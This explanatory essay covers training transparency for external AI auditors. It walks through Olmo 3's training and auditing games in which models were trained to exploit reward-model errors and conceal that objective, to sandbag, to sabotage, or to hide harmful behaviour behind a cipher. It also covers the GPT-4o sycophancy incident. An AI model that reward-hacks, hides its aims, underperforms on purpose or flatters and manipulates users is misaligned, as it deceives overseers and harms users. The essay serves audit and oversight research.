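# What Outside Reviewers Need to Know About How an AI Model Was Trained

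## How a model is trained and what a reviewer has to judge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic process called training sets these weights over weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips. The organisation that runs this process is the model's developer. Evaluators, auditors, regulators and independent researchers from outside the developer often examine the finished model. These external reviewers usually receive little besides the model itself, so they put questions to it and score the answers.

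Such scores can mislead because models trained in quite different ways can give the same answers. A reviewer mostly wants to know how reliable the model is, meaning how far its behaviour in tests will hold in use, including in situations nobody tested. Part of the evidence is the training procedure, which is everything that turned data into the finished model: the objective, the optimiser, the order of the stages, the rule for stopping, the amount of computing and the machines.

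### From raw text to a reasoning model

Few developers publish their full training procedure. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does, which makes its Olmo 3 models a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute also released the data, code, training logs and intermediate models. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on open search agents, still lists it as the newest of its line. Olmo 3 is well behind the strongest commercial models, but it went through the same broad stages. This section follows Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights and reasons in writing before it answers.

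Pre-training comes first and uses over 90% of the computing. It trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. The objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to improve, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers this average by making the model give those tokens higher probability.

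The developer chooses the text a model is trained on. Olmo's mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code, and the rest mostly from mathematics. The team chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, fitting a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the mix, and solving for the mix with the best predicted scores. Benchmarks therefore influenced the model's training data before the main training run began.

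An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors on a batch of text into small changes to its weights, and the learning rate sets the size of those changes. Olmo's learning rate rose to 0.0006 over 2,000 steps and then fell along a smooth curve. Each batch held about 8 million tokens. The team planned the curve for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped the run at 5.5 trillion. The run took nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This run used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

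Two shorter stages followed, one on richer material such as mathematics problems and one on long documents. The team did two training runs on the richer material, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices (here, the order of the data). The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests. Averaging their weights gave a model that scored 69.7, so the team kept the average. After the long-document stage, the team averaged the weights of the last three checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so the base model's exact weights never occurred in any training run.

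Post-training refers to the later stages of training that shape behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo's team used about 2.25 million examples, many of which included a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) written by other AI models. The team trained on the examples twice and tried four learning rates in parallel. It picked candidates by test scores, then asked each one a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. The team kept a weighted blend of two checkpoints.

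Next came preference tuning, which not every developer of reasoning models uses. It takes pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, and raises the probability of the strong answer relative to the weak one. An experiment on a smaller Olmo shows how much the training objective matters. The starting model averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. Training it to imitate the strong answers lowered the average to 64.5, while training it instead to prefer those same answers over the weak ones raised the average to 72.9. A reviewer who knew only which strong answers were used could not have predicted whether the average would rise or fall.

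The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, a program or model called the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward signal. Olmo had several graders. One program compared mathematics answers with a reference and gave a score of 1 or 0. Code had to pass test cases. Other programs checked whether a response met the constraints in the prompt, such as a required format. For open-ended chat, another language model scored each response between 0 and 1.

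The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the optimiser shifts probability towards the successes. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and Olmo's team discarded such groups. A cap on how far one update can shift the probabilities keeps training stable. The team also dropped a penalty for drifting from the starting model and found no ill effects.

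The first release of Olmo 3 Think had 750 steps of this. The team then continued its best run for three more weeks on 224 chips and released the result, at 2,300 steps, as Olmo 3.1 Think. It stopped because it ran out of compute, while scores were still rising. The extra steps raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

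Everything up to the first release took about 56 days, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude most of the search for the recipe, which the team did on smaller models. Such omissions are normal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a more recent model, gives chip-hours for each stage (763 for the RL run its developers kept) but excludes discarded runs, retries and experiments.

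### Three judgements, and why answers alone do not settle them

A reviewer may have to judge what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the tests can be trusted. Capability includes what the model could do if someone pushed it to, such as finding a serious flaw in a bank's software. Behaviour has to be judged separately, because a model that can write an attack may nearly always refuse to, and one that can admit ignorance may habitually bluff. Both judgements depend on the tests being trustworthy.

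An invented example shows how all three can go wrong together. Two models learn to tell whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The first model's grader applies this full rule. The second grader's author forgot the exception for century years, so that grader gives a point for any answer that matches "divisible by 4".

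A reviewer tests both models on every year from 1901 to 2099. Both give the same 199 correct answers, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is divisible by 400. When asked whether 2100 is a leap year, the model trained with the sound grader correctly answers no, but the model trained with the sloppy grader answers yes, as its training rewarded it for doing. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing the task.

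The model may know the century rule despite its wrong answer. If it can recite the rule when someone asks how the calendar works, it has the capability but the wrong tendency. The test looked thorough, but it missed the same cases as the grader. The reviewer would have known to try 2100 after reading one line of the grader's code. A careful reviewer would try 2100 anyway, because the awkward cases for leap years are well known, but nobody has a list of such cases for a general-purpose model.

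Olmo 3 reports milder examples from real training. When the team ran RL only on precise instruction-following, scores on a test of that skill (IFEval) rose but general chat scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both high. The single-subject runs also earned more reward during training than the mixed run, but did no better on the tests afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that mixing prevents some reward hacking. That explanation is a guess, but the gap between reward and test scores was measured, and someone who saw only the finished model would not know about it.

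Reviewers also need training facts to judge whether test scores can be trusted. The team searched the data for its richer-material stage and found many test questions, including the complete question sets of some benchmarks. It then trained with and without the leaked material. Removing the leaks lowered some scores considerably, including those on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Other scores did not change, and on the school-mathematics test GSM8K the model did better without the leaked questions, apparently because their format differed from the test's. Leakage therefore does not always inflate a score, but a reviewer cannot detect it or measure its effect without the training data.

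Overlap between training data and tests can also be deliberate. Olmo's RL prompts included types of constraint taken from IFEval, on which Olmo 3.1 Think scores 93.8. It scores 68.1 on IFBench, whose test constraints the team kept out of training. A reviewer who knows this will rely more on the IFBench score. Not all of the gap comes from training on the test's own constraints. Qwen 3 32B, a rival model, scores 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench, so IFBench may simply be harder. Scores also vary between runs of the same test. When the team ran its tests three times on each of 14 models, scores on the science test GPQA had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the general-knowledge test MMLU, so a one-point lead on GPQA means very little.

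### What a reviewer can get access to

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts the usual terms for access from software testing to AI. With black-box access, a reviewer can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each word. White-box access gives the reviewer everything inside the model, including the weights, and allows them to train it further. The paper also introduces the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the model was developed and how people will use it. This information consists of methods, source code, documentation, training settings, training data and the developer's internal test results.

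They object that black-box testing can show that a failure exists but not that none does, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. White-box access helps because a reviewer can use the weights to search for inputs that break the model, or fine-tune it briefly to check for dormant dangerous abilities. But reviewers still need outside-the-box access. Someone with the weights of the sloppy leap-year model might find the shortcut inside it and still not learn where it came from, or what else the model learned from the same grader.

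Outside-the-box material also has more ordinary uses. If a reviewer learns that the people who rated a model's answers came from one narrow group, the reviewer knows which biases to test for. If the developer says it fixed a flaw, the reviewer can compare the versions from before and after. Researchers who went through widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had missed. Casper and colleagues note that a short summary document is much less useful than full records of training and testing.

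There is still a fair case for querying the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Documents record what a developer did or meant to do, and the model may not have turned out as intended. That seems right, though queries provide evidence only about the inputs someone thought to try. In the leap-year example, a reviewer who has read the grader's code knows to ask about 2100, but can find out only from the model's answer whether it learned the flaw.

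Reviewers also need enough time to test the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time for testing, and propose standard levels that combine the three. They found that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

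### How training information reaches a reviewer

Some of this information is published, either in a technical report like Olmo's or in a system card, the document a developer releases with a model to describe its testing and, briefly, its training. Anyone can scrutinise what is public, including competitors, which is one reason developers hold back. Even with full disclosure, outsiders can inspect the data and logs, but *Project Greenhouse* points out that most research groups can't retrain the larger Olmo models from scratch.

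A developer can also share records in confidence. Other industries already use non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire after the review. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, and argue that such safeguards could make an auditor about as safe as an employee. An auditor might even be safer, since AI companies often hire each other's staff. These arrangements take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues list as an obstacle, along with leaks.

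Reviewers often have only the developer's word. A company might state that no grader ever scored the model's chain of thought during training. This affects monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing and why. Unless the reviewer checks the statement independently, it is a developer assurance, though it may be true. Charnock and colleagues describe the information that evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable.

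The remaining route is legal filing, in which the law requires a developer to give documents to a regulator. The regulator can demand more than a company would volunteer and can punish false statements, but it need not publish what it receives, so an independent researcher may be no better off. Reviewers outside government depend more on voluntary rules such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not specify what that means in practice.

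## An experiment in which audit teams looked for a hidden training objective

Experiments can help show whether a reviewer needs training records. In an auditing game, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, hand the model to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and give some auditors more access than others. Most later work builds on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which four teams examined a specially trained version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

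### Planting and hiding the objective

The grader for open-ended answers is often a reward model, a second AI model trained to imitate human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot trained with one can learn to exploit those mistakes. Anthropic wanted a model that did this generally, giving whatever answers it had learned reward models score highly, even if they served the user badly.

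The trainers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. Others were that they reward needless decimal places, or a film recommendation at the end of an answer. The trainers trained Haiku on AI-written documents that presented the 52 mistakes as facts about reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. After this training, the model readily said that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

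Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has published. After training it on the documents, the team generated several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the mistakes each answer exploited, and used preference tuning to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest. To teach concealment, they had a Claude model devise conversations meant to draw out a confession, then ran a second round of preference tuning that favoured answers that kept the secret. Confessions fell to almost none, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

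Anthropic tested whether the model had learned an objective or only 47 separate habits, such as putting chocolate in omelettes. It used the five mistakes it had left out of the second step, and new ones that it described to the model only at test time. The model exploited both kinds. Chocolate and decimal places have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model was pursuing high scores.

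The replication largely answers the objection that the model might have learned the last five mistakes just by reading the documents, which described all 52. Sheshadri and colleagues removed every preference example in which a held-out mistake could arise, and preference tuning still made the model exploit the held-out mistakes more often. When they instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, the behavior did not generalize to the held-out mistakes. As with Olmo, the choice between imitation and preference tuning changed what the model learned.

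### What the four teams had and what they found

The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three teams could search a representative sample of the training data, and a fourth could not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the fourth team as limited to sending queries, while the successful teams also had the model's weights.

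After a period of free investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. The three teams with data succeeded and the fourth failed.

The auditors got plenty of clues from talking to the model. It added chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when asked why, answered vaguely about depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors forced its answer to begin like a page of private notes, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the behaviours have no common theme that an outsider would guess, and a team that collects them one at a time cannot know when the list is complete.

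The successful teams solved the problem by finding the documents about reward-model mistakes, which made up a very small part of the training data. They could then read the list of mistakes in them or ask the model what it knew about the subject. Anthropic gives a time only for the best team, in which one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", checked which components became active, and then looked at the training text that activated them most.

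This astonished Anthropic at first, because it seemed to be a way to extract information the model had learned but did not disclose. Anthropic then entered the same sentence into an ordinary search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well. The internal tool did have an advantage when the search started from a symptom, such as a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the data with the recipe's text returned only other recipes. But the components active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model mistakes, and by switching these on and off Anthropic could show that they caused the model to add chocolate.

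### How much weight the result can bear

With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If access had made no difference and one team had failed for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the training data. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the weights, because the team that failed had neither. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams ranked.

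The documents also made the task easier because they described the flaw in plain English, and real training data will rarely explain what is wrong with the model. A real reward model's errors are encoded in its weights, and its developer may not know about them, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The nearest equivalent to the documents in a real audit would be the reward model itself, or a log of the answers it scored highest. The game is therefore stronger evidence for giving auditors access to whatever shaped the reward than for giving them access to training text in general.

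In other ways the game was harder than a real audit. The model had been trained to hide its objective, and few accidental flaws would be hidden like this. A real reviewer would also normally need only to find a serious problem, not list 52 symptoms of it. On the other hand, a real reviewer does not know in advance that there is anything to find. Every team had the same flawed model, so the game could not show how often auditors would report a problem in a sound one.

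### The same game with AI auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced them with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with all these tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, so access to the data did not guarantee finding the documents. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to the agents' successes. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, which may have inflated these success rates.

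Auditors without the training data can sometimes win too. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and the company tried it on the misaligned Haiku. According to Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, agents with this tool won 12–15% of the time without the training data, four to five times as often as agents with the alternatives. Dubach adds that anyone who has the data can find the problem by keyword search in seconds. But they would have to think of the right keyword, and the failures of the 2025 agents suggest that this is the hard part.

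An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what its training taught it to do. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached one to the Llama replica and asked the model 100 general questions. The model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never mentioned the underlying aim of scoring well with reward models.

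A way of questioning that works on one version of a model may also fail on another. The model in the original game revealed information about reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples when Anthropic had it complete a third-person description of its own odd behaviour, and in 1.2% when it had to write the user's side of the conversation. Both rates were close to zero in the replica, although its makers trained it in much the same way.

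### Other flaws, hidden in other ways

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 planted behaviours rather than a single objective. These included flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one behaviour, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in all. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right.

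With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that looked inside the model did worse overall, but they sometimes helped considerably. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's successes from one in 16 to eight in 16. The auditor never saw the training data, so AuditBench measures how well an auditor can do without it.

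How a behaviour was trained into a model affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. The same 14 behaviours were trained into two groups of models. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that were trained on conversations and whose later training also penalised confessions. On these harder models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With some training procedures, an audit that finds nothing is therefore much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour, and a reviewer who does not know the procedure cannot tell how much to discount the result.

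Introspection adapters did slightly better, at 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

Some audits may have failed because the model did not reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen 3 14B. The choice of comparison suggests that the screened models were the smaller Qwen versions, so the result may not apply to the Llama models used for the success rates above. However, Sheshadri and colleagues worry that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually over a long training run, because brief training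 on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly legible part of a model.

Auditors do even worse when some of the models are benign and the trainers are trying to fool the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately scores below its real ability. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received five models without being told how they had been trained. The trainers had taught two of them to imitate a weaker model on certain tests, and had given the models harmless oddities as distractions. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

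The organisers then gave the auditors 80 more hours and let them train the models. They got two of five right, which is still worse than the average from random guessing. Training did have one clear success, because a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know what a model can do than to one who wants to know whether it was sandbagging.

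Outside testing can be enough to find a model's flaw when nobody has trained the model to hide it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with three models that sabotaged Anthropic's internal work and two that did not. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits sorted all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores obscured them. The researcher found these conversations by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

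### Adding the training data and changing nothing else

The cleanest evidence on training data comes from research on detecting malicious fine-tuning. AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own examples, and a malicious customer can choose examples that remove the model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight such attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. An AI auditor gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the team repeated every audit 20 times with different tools. The table gives the share of attacks the auditor caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless job. Guessing would give 0.5.

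| What the auditor could do | Attacks caught | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Run a standard test of harmful answers | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Query and read | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Query, read and adapt the harm test to the data | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of the tools, including summaries of the data and code | 56.2% | 0.81 |

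Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the model freely, which was barely better than guessing. The large gain came when the auditor used the data to decide what to test. In one attack, the customer had taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to questions written in it. Without the training examples, the auditor would have had no reason to try the cipher. It worked out the cipher from those examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got an answer.

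The 56.2% figure is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, the full set of tools caught 6.2% of attacks, while querying, reading and the adapted test still caught 45.3%. Some false alarms had a real basis, because even harmless fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards.

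Reading the data also has limits. When only 1% of the examples were harmful, the auditor tended to miss them until it had a summary of the whole dataset. The hardest attack to detect used training data made up of number sequences written by a misaligned model. Fine-tuning on such numbers can pass on the misalignment even though they look ordinary. The auditor would have learned more from a record of which model wrote the numbers than from the numbers themselves.

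Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar gap between querying a model and reading its training data. They trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only query the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. A monitoring model that read random samples of the training data flagged planted examples, though its warnings became less accurate as the examples became rarer.

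The best kind of access depends on the reviewer's question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits while varying the number of queries, the computing power and the access to the model's internals. More queries and computing power helped most in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing documentation and logs in the same way, but have not done so. None of these games compared a team that had the optimiser settings, the stopping rule or the compute figures with a team that did not.

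## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally introduced a flaw comparable to those researchers had planted for the audits, through an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later named the training change it suspected was the cause and described how the update had passed its tests, so it is possible to work out what an outside reviewer could have done with the same information.

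### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It did not mention any change to the reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's personality. He admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

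Users soon posted examples. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

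Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model from late March, which took about a day. That version was sycophantic too. Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

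In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but gave little detail. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, identified a specific change to the reward.

### How a second reward can change which answer wins

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

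Neither post gives the formula or the weights. The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted sum. An example with invented numbers shows how adding the second signal can change the result. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model drafts two answers. The primary grader gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Another grader, which predicts the user's rating, gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If the predicted rating has weight *w*, an answer's total reward is (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × predicted rating.

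| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The candid answer leads by 0.2 on the primary score and trails by 0.6 on the predicted rating. If the predicted rating has weight *w*, the two answers tie when 0.2 × (1 − *w*) = 0.6 × *w*, which gives *w* = 0.25. Training favours the candid answer below that weight, though less strongly as *w* rises, and favours the flattering answer above it, even though the graders' scores are the same throughout.

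Other changes can shift the weight on ratings at which the flattering answer wins. Suppose the update also improves the model's memory, so that it can praise the plan in more personal terms, and the primary grader now gives the flattering answer 0.7. With the memory change alone, the candid answer still wins, 0.8 to 0.7. With only a weight of 0.2 on ratings, it wins 0.70 to 0.66. With both changes, the flattering answer wins 0.74 to 0.70. A developer that tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened, because it tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone.

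The result also depends on how strongly training favours high-reward answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealisation in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under this idealisation, if a model gives the flattering answer in the table 10% of the time before training and the other answer the rest of the time, training with β = 50 changes the 10% to 1.5% if the ratings have weight 0.2, and to 45% if they have weight 0.3. With β = 10, the figures are 7% and 14%.

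Meta has published actual reward weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of one reward, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so this set-up differs slightly from the weighted sum above.

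| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, but it also received the most hearts in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

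OpenAI's diagnosis is less certain. It called the account an "early assessment" and thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports a training run without the new signal, which would be the obvious check. The March version had also flattered people, apparently before the signal existed, so the signal can't be the whole cause. User ratings may still have contributed in March, since OpenAI said in its first post that it already used them to teach its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the April failure on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

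### What OpenAI's tests showed before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

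OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B test had the same weakness as the leap-year test. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ratings, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering.

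The only warning came from staff. Experienced OpenAI employees chat with each new model, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI had been warned specifically about sycophancy.

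OpenAI had to weigh favourable metrics against the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### What a reviewer could have done with one sentence

If OpenAI had told an outside reviewer only that the reward now included user ratings, the reviewer could have predicted the direction of the problem. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had reported that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings.

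The reviewer could then have written tests for flattery, such as asking for an opinion on a bad plan, stating a false belief to see whether the model corrects it, or submitting the same essay once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Running these tests on the new version and the March version before it would have shown whether flattery had increased. The reviewer would also have needed to test an older version, because the March one was already too flattering to be a good baseline. Some of the test conversations should have used ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI found can make sycophancy worse.

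Average scores could still have misled the reviewer. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. To detect this, a reviewer would have to pose as a vulnerable user, as the person who feigned an eating disorder did.

Any reviewer could have tested for sycophancy without a tip, since it was a known weakness. But reviewers have little time, and nothing in the release notes suggested that they should spend it on sycophancy rather than, say, mathematics.

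The reviewer could not have told from the sentence how much flattery to expect. In the worked example, the sentence is true at a weight of 0.2, where the candid answer wins, and at 0.3, where the candid answer loses. It is also true of both Meta's moderate version and the version that kept saying goodbye. It leaves out how strongly training optimised for the reward, what the primary signal penalised, and the changes to memory and data in the same update.

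A reviewer with access to the reward itself could have checked whether it favoured sycophancy before the training run. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training optimises only weakly for the reward, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief earn more on average than answers that correct it. To test for this, a reviewer could collect prompts that contain false beliefs, sample answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and compare the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. The averages are a less reliable guide when training optimises strongly, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can then dominate. Training also has little sycophancy to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief beforehand.

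This case suggests that disclosure is not enough. OpenAI knew its own weights and every other change in the update, and it released the update anyway. Nobody had used that knowledge to build a release test for flattery, and the people who noticed something wrong could not stop the launch.

### What OpenAI changed and what it has disclosed since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones.

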